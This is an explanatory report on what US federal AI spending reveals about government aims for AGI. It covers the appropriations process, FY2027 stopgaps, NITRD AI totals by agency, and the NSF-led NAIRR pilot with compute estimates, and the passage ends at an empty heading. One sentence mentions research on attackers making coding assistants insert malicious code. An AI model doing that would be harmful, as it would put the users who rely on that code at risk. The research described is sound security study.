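# What federal AI budgets reveal about US government aims for artificial general intelligence

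## What can a budget reveal about a government's aims for AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work, across fields, at least as well as people. Companies including OpenAI and Google DeepMind say they are trying to build it. The United States government also pays for a great deal of AI, but it is harder to tell whether anyone in it is aiming at AGI. Speeches and strategy papers don't commit anyone to anything, whereas the federal budget records what officials and legislators were willing to pay for. An aim inferred from spending is called a revealed priority.

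*Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026), a report by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of Congress, explains that the United States has no central research budget. Each agency funds research that serves its own mission, sometimes from accounts that also cover other things. AI money is in those accounts under many names, so the evidence takes some work to find.

### Four things money can buy

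Money for AI can pay for the researchers, experiments and training runs needed to build more general models, with abilities their predecessors lacked. It can pay for running existing models, as when a department buys commercial chatbot licenses for its staff. It can pay for applying AI to one task, such as finding tumors in scans or steering a drone. It can also pay for supplies, meaning chips, electricity, data centers and data.

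Only spending on building AI is direct evidence of an aim to reach AGI, because a government could run and apply AI on a vast scale and be content to let companies build it. Spending on supplies is ambiguous. The same data center can train a frontier model (a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time) one month and forecast the weather the next, so to infer the government's aim we need to know who uses the data center and for what.

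### The path of a federal dollar

A federal fiscal year (FY) runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named after the year it ends in. FY2027 began on 1 October 2026, but work on its budget started long before. Each agency drafts its own budget, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revises and approves the drafts, and the President sends Congress the resulting budget request. The FY2027 request dates from April 2026 and has no force until Congress acts.

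Congress then passes two kinds of law. An authorization permits a programme and may cap its spending, while an appropriation provides the money. A programme with a $1 billion authorization therefore has no money to spend until Congress appropriates some.

Congress appropriates money in twelve annual bills. According to *Appropriations Watch*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, a budget watchdog, the Budget Committees propose an overall sum in a resolution that the President does not sign, and the Appropriations Committees divide it among their subcommittees. This division affects which programs compete most directly for money. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, shares a bill with NASA and the Justice Department, so an extra dollar for its AI grants competes far more directly with space programs and law enforcement than with weapons.

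Appropriations bills mostly set sums for large accounts. Congress usually puts its instructions on particular programmes in the explanatory statements that accompany the bills, and agencies describe the programmes more fully in their budget justifications. An analyst who reads only the law can therefore miss an AI programme.

Once a bill becomes law, the agency has budget authority, which is permission to sign contracts and award grants. Doing so creates an obligation, or a commitment to spend the money. The agency pays out the cash later, as the contractor or university does the work. The lag can be long because Congress gives the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which budget documents since late 2025 also call the Department of War) two years to commit its research money. FY2023 appropriations can therefore turn up in FY2024 spending. Budget authority also doesn't guarantee that an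 agency will commit the money. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service warned that grant terminations, frozen funds and staff cuts could disrupt agencies' use of their FY2026 money.

The amounts recorded at these stages can differ by billions of dollars. Congress held FY2025 funding at the FY2024 level, yet federal R&D fell from $202.3 billion in FY2024, by OMB's count of actual transactions, to an estimated $192.2 billion in FY2025. The Congressional Research Service listed several possible causes for the 5% drop, including money carried over from earlier years and transfers out of research, but could not determine which was right.

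Congress can also provide money outside the twelve annual bills through reconciliation, a process that lets the Senate pass a special budget bill by simple majority. Budget documents list this money as mandatory and the annual money as discretionary. The combined total can rise even when discretionary funding falls. The President's FY2026 request showed Pentagon R&D rising by 23%, to $112.9 billion, but $37.1 billion of that was to come from a reconciliation bill that Congress had not yet passed. Without that money, Pentagon R&D would have fallen by 18%.

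For FY2027 the administration wants another $350 billion for defense through reconciliation, on top of a regular request of $1.154 trillion. Senators have resisted part of this approach. Their draft bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular appropriations, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. Mitch McConnell, who chairs the defense subcommittee, called deterrence a project "bigger than one-time surges of cash" when the committee released the bill (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The distinction matters for AI too, because a laboratory that gets money once can buy machines but will struggle to keep a research team together for ten years.

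One-time funding can also be a misleading guide to a government's current aims, because it can remain in place after the government drops the project it was meant for. Smith (2026) reports in *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027* that the 2025 reconciliation act set aside $2.6 billion for Gateway, a space station in lunar orbit that NASA has since decided not to build. NASA needs permission from Congress to use the money for anything else.

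When Congress misses the start of the fiscal year, it passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap that keeps agencies running, usually at the previous year's level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027* (2026), an August draft of the first FY2027 stopgap, would keep agencies at their FY2026 rate and forbid them to start any project that had no funding in FY2026. It would also forbid the Pentagon to speed up production lines. Under guidance from OMB (2025), "projects or activities" usually means the whole account when calculating how much money an agency gets, but the specific activity when deciding whether something is a forbidden new start. An agency can therefore have plenty of money in an account and still not be allowed to start a new AI programme within it.

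Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap, which budget officials call anomalies, or let the stopgap run for the whole year. In FY2025 a single continuing resolution covered all twelve bills, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Full-Year Continuing Resolutions*.

### Where fiscal 2027 stands

The House passed the first FY2027 stopgap on 1 September 2026, ABC News reported, and it was due to expire on 11 December. On 23 November, the Highland County Press reported in *U.S. Senate inches forward on govt. funding as shutdown deadline looms* that no FY2027 spending bill had become law. The House had passed three of the twelve. The Senate Appropriations Committee had published the text of all its versions, including the last five, defense among them, on 16 November.

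On 8 December the leaders of both parties on the House Appropriations Committee introduced a second stopgap. According to the committee, it includes two full-year funding bills, one for Congress and one for military construction and veterans. Agencies covered by the other ten bills, including the Pentagon, the Energy Department and NSF, would run on stopgap funding until 19 March 2027. The House leaders left out $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defense project, one of several exceptions the White House had requested. Senate leaders wanted a much broader package that included the annual defense authorization and a farm bill. Smith found it unclear how the two chambers would agree before the deadline. A lapse would be the third of the calendar year, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026).

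As of 8 December 2026, FY2027 had a budget request and committee proposals, but no enacted full-year figure for any of the main agencies that fund AI. Their latest enacted figures are for FY2026.

### Revealed preference, and why governments are awkward subjects

The idea of inferring aims from purchases comes from economics. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to describe what consumers want without asking them or measuring their satisfaction. A shopper who buys basket *x* when basket *y* would have cost no more has revealed a preference for *x* over *y*.

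Samuelson needed the choices to be consistent, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. At prices *p*, a basket *x* costs *p·x*. If a shopper buys *x* at prices *p* when another basket *y* costs no more (*p·y* ≤ *p·x*), then the shopper should buy *y* at other prices *q* only if *x* is unaffordable at those prices (*q·x* > *q·y*). A shopper who breaks this rule has either changed preferences or never had stable ones.

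All this assumes a single decision-maker with stable preferences, choosing among options that the observer can see. The federal government fits that description poorly. For NSF in FY2027, the White House requested $3.96 billion, the House committee proposed $7 billion and the Senate committee's draft has $8.83 billion, against $8.75 billion enacted for FY2026, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy group. Each proposal shows the preference of the body that made it rather than of the government as a whole, and the figure that becomes law will be a compromise that perhaps nobody would have chosen alone.

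Officials who expect Congress to restore the money can propose a cut at little risk to themselves, so a request is weaker evidence of what they would do if the decision were theirs. For FY2026, the White House had also asked for a deep cut at NSF, and Congress enacted more than double the funding requested.

Voting adds another difficulty, which the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. A committee's majority preferences can be inconsistent even when each member's preferences are consistent. For example, a committee of three equal blocs might have to choose between a computing cluster for AI, a medical AI programme and a chip factory. One bloc ranks them cluster, medicine, factory. Another ranks them medicine, factory, cluster. The last ranks them factory, cluster, medicine. In paired votes the cluster beats medicine, medicine beats the factory, and the factory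 beats the cluster, each time by two blocs to one. What the committee funds therefore depends on the order in which the chair calls the votes, and an outsider who sees only the winner learns little about the committee's priorities.

Part of a budget cut can reflect the end of projects chosen by individual members of Congress, rather than a judgment of the agency. The FY2027 request for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, is $993.2 million (54%) below the FY2026 enacted level. About $663 million of the FY2026 money was for one-time projects that Congress had directed, according to figures in *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee background paper for a hearing. Excluding those projects, the request still cuts NIST's funding by about $330 million, roughly a third of the total drop.

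Budgets also carry over spending from the previous year, which makes them a less reliable guide to current aims. Under a stopgap, the law keeps an AI programme at its FY2026 rate because Congress has not passed anything else, so the rate is almost no evidence of what anyone wants for AI in FY2027. Regular bills have a milder form of the problem, because staff, leases and multi-year grants are already in place and somebody would have to fight to remove them. Changes in funding therefore deserve more weight than levels. The best evidence is a change that one side gave up something else to get, that both chambers accepted and that an agency then carried out.

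A budget is still some evidence of a government's aims. An attempt to build AGI would cost a lot, and the spending would have to appear somewhere in the budget unless the programme was secret or the support never passed through an appropriation.

### Four questions for any budget line

1. What is its stated purpose, in the official text?
2. What does the money buy?
3. Is it large enough to matter to frontier AI?
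4. What did the government give up for it?

Budgets tend to describe their purposes in grand terms. NIST houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. The FY2027 request would add about $16 million to CAISI's budget, for a total of $27 million, and officials justify the increase by appealing to America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". Most of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. This work is useful and suggests that officials take frontier models seriously, but it does not build one. Testing fits none of the four uses of money very well, so it makes sense to look at the activity itself before categorizing it.

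Whether a budget is large enough depends on what the money buys. Most of the price of training a frontier model is for compute (the computing power used to train or run AI models), and a budget far below that price will not produce one, whatever purpose the agency states. Research ideas cost less, and a grant of a few million dollars could in principle pay for a method that every AI company later adopts. A small budget is therefore stronger evidence that the government will not build a frontier model than that it will not contribute to one.

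The most revealing part of a budget is usually what officials gave up, which is also the hardest to establish. In the NIST programme that includes CAISI, the FY2027 request would raise funding for AI work by $17 million, to $73 million, while cutting quantum science by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. Because the three fields share one programme's budget, the cuts and the increase together are better evidence of a priority than the increase alone. Since this is a request, it is evidence only of the administration's priorities.

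### An invented line, worked through

Suppose the FY2028 budget request includes $120 million for a new line, "General Discovery Models", at an imaginary Federal Science Office. Its stated purpose is to develop general-purpose AI that can reason across the sciences. The wording of a budget line is unlikely to come much closer to describing AGI.

According to the office's budget justification, $66 million of the sum goes to renting computers to run models that companies have already trained. Another $30 million goes to laboratories that will apply those models to batteries and proteins, and $18 million to cleaning and storing data. The remaining $6 million, 5% of the total, funds research on new training methods, the only item that could make models more general.

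Suppose that one frontier training run costs $1 billion. The $6 million would cover 0.6% of a run, and even the full $120 million would cover only 12%. At $300,000 each, $6 million would employ twenty researchers for a year but leave no money for compute, so they could not test a good idea at scale.

The office's total budget is flat. It found $90 million by closing an older machine-learning programme and transferring its staff, and $30 million by cutting ocean research. The real shift towards AI is therefore $30 million, a quarter of the headline figure.

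The fiscal year opens under a stopgap funding bill, and the office's lawyers have to work out whether the renamed programme is a new start, which the bill forbids. In March, Congress agrees on $70 million for the new line and nothing for the old one. The old programme had $90 million, so the office's AI funding has fallen by $20 million in a year when the press reported a new $120 million push.

The request shows that the White House wanted scientists to use AI more and was willing to take money from ocean research to fund this, while the law shows that Congress was less keen. Both are at most faint evidence that anybody wanted to build AGI. The evidence would be much stronger if $100 million of the $120 million had gone to training new models, the sum had grown tenfold over the next few years, and Congress had closed a laboratory to pay for it.

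## How much federal research money goes to AI, and to which agencies?

No appropriations bill has a line for AI research as a whole. The closest thing to an official total is a crosscut, a table that adds up spending on one subject across many agencies. The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which coordinates federal computing research, compiles one every year and has counted AI separately since the FY2020 request. The latest edition is the White House National Science and Technology Council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2026 Budget Request* (2026). Its AI figures add up to about $4.2 billion for FY2025, or roughly 2% of all federal R&D that year.

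### How the count works

Agencies sort their computing research into twelve areas, including AI, robotics, cybersecurity and large-scale data management. If a programme is mainly about AI, its whole budget goes in the AI area. For programmes in the other eleven areas, agencies report how much of the money supports AI, and the council lists those amounts in a separate table. The AI total is the AI area's budget plus those amounts, and should count each dollar only once.

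AI research can be hard to separate from related fields in the federal budget. The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) places research on machine learning, or on chips optimized for neural networks, in the AI area. It places robots under robotics and general brain-inspired computing under high-end computing, and counts only the AI portion of each as AI. The Energy Department's Office of Science requested $119.5 million for AI research in FY2020, of which $71 million was in the AI area, $38.7 million in supercomputers and their applications, and $9.8 million in research on new high-end computers, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Report Increases Focus on AI* (2019).

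Government-wide, the totals are as follows, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Programmes mainly about AI | AI share of other programmes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 (actual) | 2,237.0 | 1,674.3 | 3,911.3 |
| FY2025 (estimated) | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 |
| FY2026 (requested) | 1,834.0 | 988.8 | 2,822.8 |

"Actual" refers to final budget authority, not cash paid out. The FY2025 estimates are based on enacted appropriations. The FY2026 row shows only the President's May 2025 request.

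These totals are much less certain than their decimal places suggest. In November 2024, the National Science and Technology Council put AI research for FY2024 at $2,977.5 million, excluding $35.7 million of supplemental money. Eighteen months later, its figures for the same year totaled $3,911.3 million, 31% more.

Part of the increase looks like relabeling. In the 2024 edition, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, classed 30.5% of its large-scale data research as AI in each of the three years covered. In the 2026 edition, the share is 40.3%, again in all three years. Such constant shares suggest that NIH applies a fixed ratio instead of adding up individual grants. The higher ratio alone added about $130 million to the FY2024 AI total, while NIH's data research as a whole hardly grew.

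### A medical agency comes first

The breakdown below includes the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in the Pentagon's total and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear weapons, in the Energy Department's. Figures are in millions of dollars and may not add up because of rounding.

| Agency | Mainly AI, FY2025 est. | AI share of other programmes, FY2025 est. | Total, FY2025 est. | Total, FY2026 request |
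|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 289.2 | 975.7 | 1,264.9 | 748.2 |
| NSF | 549.4 | 340.7 | 890.1 | 516.7 |
| Pentagon | 753.8 | 100.7 | 854.5 | 636.1 |
| Energy Department | 481.0 | 164.7 | 645.7 | 530.9 |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H) | 0 | 158.2 | 158.2 | 50.1 |
| Agriculture Department | 102.0 | 9.1 | 111.1 | 99.3 |
| NIST | 47.1 | 8.4 | 55.5 | 54.1 |
| Veterans Affairs | 49.0 | 0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
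| Homeland Security | 9.6 | 32.0 | 41.6 | 43.6 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 38.3 | 0 | 38.3 | 36.4 |
| All others | 38.1 | 44.6 | 82.7 | 56.6 |
| Total | 2,357.4 | 1,833.9 | 4,191.3 | 2,822.8 |

NIH has the largest share of the FY2025 total at 30%, compared with 21% for NSF. ARPA-H and the other health agencies bring the health department's share to 35%. NIH also led in the 2024 edition, when it used the lower ratio, so the relabeling is not why it ranks first.

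NIH ranks first because its total includes the AI share of programmes that are not mainly about AI. That share makes up 77% of the total, and more than half of it, $533.1 million, comes from research on managing and analyzing large datasets. Among programmes mainly about AI, NIH ranks fourth, behind the Pentagon, NSF and the Energy Department.

According to the explanations agencies gave for their FY2025 requests, NIH planned to expand AI research on Alzheimer's disease and dementia, start work on large models for health and vision, and spend more on managing medical images and digital pathology slides. Most of this work applies AI to medicine or prepares data for it. A government aiming for AGI would be unlikely to concentrate its money here, although someone training a model on tissue slides could accidentally discover a method that makes AI more general.

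NIH's research budget is so large that a modest fraction of it exceeds what most other agencies spend on AI. Its lead doesn't necessarily mean that anyone decided medicine should come first in federal AI research. The ranking reflects the missions Congress gave these agencies long before commercial chatbots existed, more than what officials now want from AI.

The ranking of NSF second and the Pentagon third is less certain. DARPA reports no AI spending in programmes outside its AI area, including $730.8 million of electronics research in FY2025. If just 5% of that electronics research supported AI, the Pentagon would overtake NSF.

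### The proposed cut of one-third

The FY2026 request would have reduced the AI total by $1,368.5 million, or 33%, from the FY2025 estimate. Cuts at NIH and NSF would have made up 65% of the reduction. AI's share of all federal R&D would have fallen from 2.2% to 1.6%, based on the Congressional Research Service's figure of $181.4 billion for the total FY2026 R&D request.

The cut to AI was part of a wider cut to computing research, which would have fallen by 33%, from $11.6 billion to $7.8 billion. AI's share would have stayed at 36%. But the administration would have cut programmes mainly about AI by 22%, compared with 35% for the other eleven areas combined. The gap would have been widest at NSF, where the AI area would have lost 25% and the rest of computing research 70%. Electronics was the only area that would have grown, by 18%, because of DARPA.

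The request shows that AI was something of a priority. Officials wanted to cut civilian research but chose to cut AI less than related fields, and the deeper cuts to those fields make this better evidence than a speech. But they still requested less money for AI research than the government was already spending. Officials planning a national push towards AGI would have little reason to do that, unless they expected the work to happen in companies or in parts of the budget that NITRD does not count.

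The National Science and Technology Council gives two reasons for the fall. First, agencies tend to spend more than they request in high-priority fields, because they receive and fund more proposals that fit those priorities. Comparing one year's estimate with the next year's request therefore exaggerates any drop. Second, agencies are looking for efficiencies and cost savings.

The point about requests has some merit, because the later estimate for FY2025 was 26% higher than the request of $3,316.1 million. The FY2026 request is 15% lower than the FY2025 request, a fall less than half the headline figure. But at least one big agency now counts more of its work as AI than it did in 2024, so the fall would probably have been larger than 15% under constant definitions.

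Efficiency explains much less. An agency can save some money by merging programmes or cutting overheads, but cutting NSF's computing research outside AI by 70% means funding fewer projects.

### What Congress did instead

Congress did not adopt all of the President's request. NSF, for example, got more than double what he had requested. Full-year appropriations for FY2026 were already law when the council published its supplement in May 2026, and according to a footnote, the supplement's FY2026 figures do not necessarily match final spending.

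Congress did not, however, enact a total for AI. Agencies work out later how much of their money went to AI, so there is no enacted FY2026 figure to compare with the $2,822.8 million request. The House Science Committee notes that NSF's latest budget documents don't contain an FY2026 estimate for AI either. NIST does have an enacted figure of $56 million for AI work in its programme on emerging technologies.

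NSF's overall budget fell by only 3% between FY2025 and FY2026, from $9.06 billion to $8.75 billion. Unless NSF moved a lot of money between fields, its AI funding in FY2026 should therefore be much closer to the FY2025 estimate of $890 million than to the requested $517 million.

No NITRD supplement for FY2027 appears to have come out by 8 December 2026. The delay is not unusual, since the FY2026 edition appeared a year after the request it describes. Until the supplement is published, figures have to come from individual agencies. NSF requested $655.2 million for AI by its own method of counting, and $821.3 million for all computing research in the NITRD programme. R&D World reported that the FY2027 request would cut NIH by $5 billion, to roughly $41 billion, and ARPA-H from $1.5 billion to $945 million.

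If NIH keeps applying fixed ratios and the cut of about 11% falls evenly on its programmes, its AI total would drop by about $140 million without anyone making a decision about AI. Congress may again refuse such cuts, since appropriators in both chambers have already proposed far more for NSF than the President requested.

This is hard to reconcile with the administration's statements. In its memorandum on research priorities for FY2027, the White House (2025) said that it wanted America to be the "unrivaled world leader" in technologies including AI. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that the government made this pledge in July 2026, the same day the White House's senior science adviser told Congress that overall research funding would decline in 2027. The pledge is larger than the entire FY2025 AI total. But a pledge provides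 no money by itself, and it adds nothing to federal research if agencies meet it by relabeling grants or taking funds from other fields.

### Why other official totals differ

NSF and NITRD figures for NSF's AI funding move in opposite directions. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of NSF's FY2026 budget request, shows funding rising 3%, from $635.7 million in FY2024 to $655.2 million requested for FY2026. The NITRD figures for NSF fall 37% over the same period, from $824.9 million to $516.7 million.

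Both sets of figures are official, and they can support opposite claims about whether NSF's AI budget is going up or down. NITRD covers research in networking and information technology. NSF's table covers AI across the agency, and NSF warns that the amounts may overlap with other topics. In that table, AI money for biology would rise from $20 million to $50 million, and for geoscience programmes from about $2 million to $24 million. AI money for the computer science directorate, where one would expect most of the work on AI itself, would fall from $342 million to $285 million.

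When it presented the FY2021 request, NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* warned that its AI figures are comparable only with other AI figures that NITRD reports.

The crosscut also has large gaps, some of them in places where an AGI effort might plausibly sit:

- **Intelligence research.** The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for the spy agencies, takes part in NITRD but has no row in the budget tables. The National Security Agency takes part too, and the council does not name it among the bodies included in the Pentagon's total.
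- **Weapons and other equipment.** NITRD counts research and development, so drones and other AI-enabled systems that the Pentagon buys for use in the field fall outside it.
- **Commercial AI.** When a department pays for chatbot licenses or access to a company's model for routine work, it is buying a service, and the cost does not count as research.
- **Some reconciliation money.** The 2025 reconciliation act gave NNSA $115 million for AI, according to the House Science Committee. That exceeds everything the council lists for NNSA's AI research in FY2025 ($85.5 million) or in the FY2026 request ($82.3 million), so the crosscut probably leaves it out.

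The $4.2 billion is therefore a fair guide to open, research-focused AI spending, but not to total government spending on AI. A secret programme could still exist. However, it is hard to argue that the ordinary research agencies are jointly running a large AGI project, because their AI money is spread over at least twenty agencies and much of it supports other work.

### From $973.5 million to a target of $32 billion

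The series began with an order from President Trump in February 2019 that told agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. The first figure was a request of $973.5 million for FY2020, which covered only civilian agencies because defense agencies did not release the details. Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, said separately that the Pentagon was putting nearly $1 billion into AI through DARPA and other programs, Federal Budget IQ reported.

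The civilian request rose to $1.5 billion for FY2021. NITRD described this as 54.3% above the FY2020 request and 34.4% above what Congress enacted for FY2020, which implies that Congress provided about $1.1 billion, more than the request even in that first year.

Later editions included the Pentagon's research, which made up $651 million of the $3,122 million total by FY2023, although NITRD's web page still describes the series as "nondefense". Civilian requests alone grew from $973.5 million in FY2020 to about $2.6 billion in FY2025, then fell to $2.2 billion in FY2026. The FY2026 request is still more than double the FY2020 one, before adjusting for inflation and for changes in what agencies call AI. A chart that runs from the FY2020 civilian request to the $4.2 billion estimate for FY2025 shows AI research more than quadrupling, partly because the later figure includes military research.

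The growth looks small next to what the government's own advisers recommended. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created to study AI's importance for defense and competitiveness, urged Congress to double civilian AI research funding every year until it reached $32 billion in FY2026. That figure roughly matched federal spending on biomedical research, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), a think tank later founded by the commission's chair, Eric Schmidt. SCSP calls the $32 billion a spending goal, not an end in itself. The figure reflected a judgment that AI deserved to rank with medicine, rather than an estimate of the cost of specific projects or of AGI.

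In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators adopted the same $32 billion figure in a roadmap, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*. They also excluded defense, but they applied the sum to AI "innovation", a broader category than research. Their list included unfunded parts of the CHIPS and Science Act and help for local election offices to prepare for AI. Much of that would not appear in NITRD's tables, so the research crosscut would have shown less than $32 billion even if the senators had secured the full amount.

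SCSP compared the target with a NITRD spending figure of roughly $3 billion, but that figure includes the Pentagon and the target does not. Without the Pentagon, the FY2024 figure available at the time was about $2.3 billion. The FY2025 estimate, also without the Pentagon, is $3.3 billion, a tenth of the target.

The commission wanted funding to reach $32 billion in FY2026. The President requested $2.2 billion for civilian AI research that year, or 7% of that target. Congress probably provided more than he requested, but the FY2026 appropriations for the main research agencies left no room for a tenfold increase. Legislators had a specific target, supported by senators in both parties and by a security argument, but they chose to spend the money on other things in five consecutive budgets.

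## What do the National Science Foundation and the National AI Research Resource pay for?

NSF is the civilian agency most likely to fund research that makes AI itself more general, because it spends the most on programmes mainly about AI. The university researchers it supports can invent new methods but rarely have the computing power to test them on large models. NSF leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers free computing time, data and access to commercial models to help reduce this shortage.

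### The compute gap

*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling about every five months. Industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found none from academia.

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers and found that the typical respondent could use four GPUs, the chips that train most AI models, for days at a time. 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The A100, a common data-center GPU, cost about $19,000. With four A100s, a researcher can train small models or study finished ones, but cannot test whether a promising training method still works at a thousand times the scale.

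### A $2.6 billion plan and a cheaper pilot

In a 2020 law, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) that researchers would share. The task force had twelve technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organizations. In their final report in January 2023, they proposed that federal agencies oversee NAIRR and an independent organization run it. Researchers would use a single portal to reach computers, datasets and software from many providers.

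The task force estimated that the National AI Research Resource would cost $2.6 billion over six years. About $2.25 billion of that would pay for computing and other resources, and the operating organization would need $55–65 million a year. The plan would have cost an average of about $430 million a year, equal to 45% of NSF's total planned AI spending for FY2025.

NSF instead launched a pilot in January 2024, relying mostly on computers that the government already funded and on donations from companies. The first awards, that spring, went to 35 projects. By September 2026 the pilot had supported over 800 research projects, by NSF's count. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch 2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators.

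The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) pilot was due to expire in January 2026, GovExec (2026) reported, but NSF is now making it permanent. In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The center's staff will build the portal, coordinate the providers and train users. They cannot use the award to buy computers or pay for research directly, according to GrantExec's summary of the terms in *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. The award comes to $7 million a year, about an eighth of the task force's lowest estimate of what an operator would need.

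NAIRR's future funding is uncertain. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposes to take NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", but its chapter on AI gives no separate amount for NAIRR. The program also lacks permanent status in law. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to establish it formally, MeriTalk reported.

### Who supplies the compute

Companies and nonprofits support NAIRR through in-kind contributions, meaning computing time, model access or services instead of cash. NSF lists 28 nongovernmental partners, and these are some of their pledges:

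| Partner | Pledge |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $30 million, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits |
| Datavant | $2.6 million in tools for linking private data, and staff time |
| Vocareum | $2.4 million in software and cloud access for 20,000 students |
| OpenAI | Up to $1.25 million in model access |
| Voltage Park | 1 million hours on H100 GPUs |
| EleutherAI | 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model for scientific research |
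| Anthropic | Model access for 10 researchers on climate projects |

Including two smaller ones, the pledges with a dollar value total about $57 million, 87% of it from NVIDIA and Microsoft. The companies probably spend less than that, since a cloud credit costs its provider less than the list price. The supply is also unreliable. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) listed the cloud services of NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "On Pause" in January 2026.

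The federal contribution is harder to value in dollars, because agencies mostly lend time on machines that also serve other users. NSF has added some smaller sums, including $9.8 million for Delta and DeltaAI, two systems in Illinois. Most of the first NAIRR projects were to use Delta, according to NCSA's *NSF Awards Additional $9.8 Million for Delta, DeltaAI*. Another supplement gave each of 30 projects at the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center its own AI or data specialist, which may help more than extra computing time would if the researcher is, for example, a biologist who has never used a supercomputer.

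Dahan and colleagues list federally supported systems with a total of 1,360 H100-class GPUs and about 900 A100s, the previous generation. NAIRR users get only part of this capacity. DeltaAI has 456 of the newer GPUs, but most of its time is allocated through ACCESS, NSF's general programme for sharing supercomputers, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations*. The award that supports ACCESS ends in 2027.

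### What size of model could a project train?

*Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025), a guide for applicants, gives an example of an excellent proposal. In the example, the applicants request 50,000 hours on A100 GPUs, plus some time on another type of chip, for about 200 training runs.

This is one example, not a measured average, but it seems fairly generous by the pilot's standards. The biochemist David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a system in Texas. NVIDIA gave projects at least four of its DGX machines for at least a month. At eight GPUs per machine, that minimum is about 23,000 GPU-hours.

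If the applicants put all 50,000 A100 hours into a single run, the arithmetic would be as follows:

1. An A100 can perform up to 3.1 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Assume that training achieves 40% of that, or 1.24 × 10¹⁴.
2. 50,000 hours is 1.8 × 10⁸ seconds, so the total compute *C* is about 2.2 × 10²² calculations.
3. Training a language model takes roughly six calculations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, *C* ≈ 6*ND*.
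4. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that about 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Setting *D* = 20*N* gives *C* ≈ 120*N*².
5. *N* is therefore √(2.2 × 10²² / 120), or about 14 billion parameters, and the model would need about 270 billion tokens of text.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 14 times as much compute to train as a whole allocation provides. Researchers would also be unwise to spend it all on one run, because they need to compare designs and recover from mistakes. Split evenly over 200 runs, the allocation could train models of about 1 billion parameters each.

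Projects have to use their computing time within twelve months. Over a full year, 50,000 GPU-hours equals fewer than six GPUs running nonstop. That is much more than four GPUs for a few days, but not enough for a professor to compete with OpenAI.

The pilot set no upper limit on requests, so suppose that one project got all 1,360 of the newer GPUs for a year, locking out every other user. If each GPU is twice as fast as an A100, the project could run about 1.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, roughly half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. NAIRR is therefore far too small to be a hidden frontier-model programme, but it could still help someone discover a method in small models that a company later applies at larger scale.

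### What the projects study

Many NAIRR projects apply AI to a particular science. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a model trained on 134 million pairs of images and descriptions to identify crop pests, and another that helps plan radiation treatment for cervical cancer. With NVIDIA's help, other teams have trained models of fluids and molecules, as well as an AI system that drafts reports on disease outbreaks.

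Others study AI itself. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette tested whether attackers could make coding assistants insert malicious code into normal-looking programs. Northeastern University is building a service that lets scientists inspect the internal computations of large language models. A Cornell team built KnotGym, a simulated world in which AI systems try to tie and untie knots. The systems did well at simple untying but worse as the knots became more complex.

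KnotGym tests a general ability, spatial reasoning, so it is closer to AGI research than the pest model is. But NAIRR's official focus areas are scientific discovery, automation, sensitive data, simulation, open-source tools and training, along with making AI more secure and easier to understand. Training larger general-purpose models is at most a secondary use. The pilot's example uses include "scaling up AI model training", but the allocations are so small that only projects starting with very little could use them to scale up.

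### Institutes and grants

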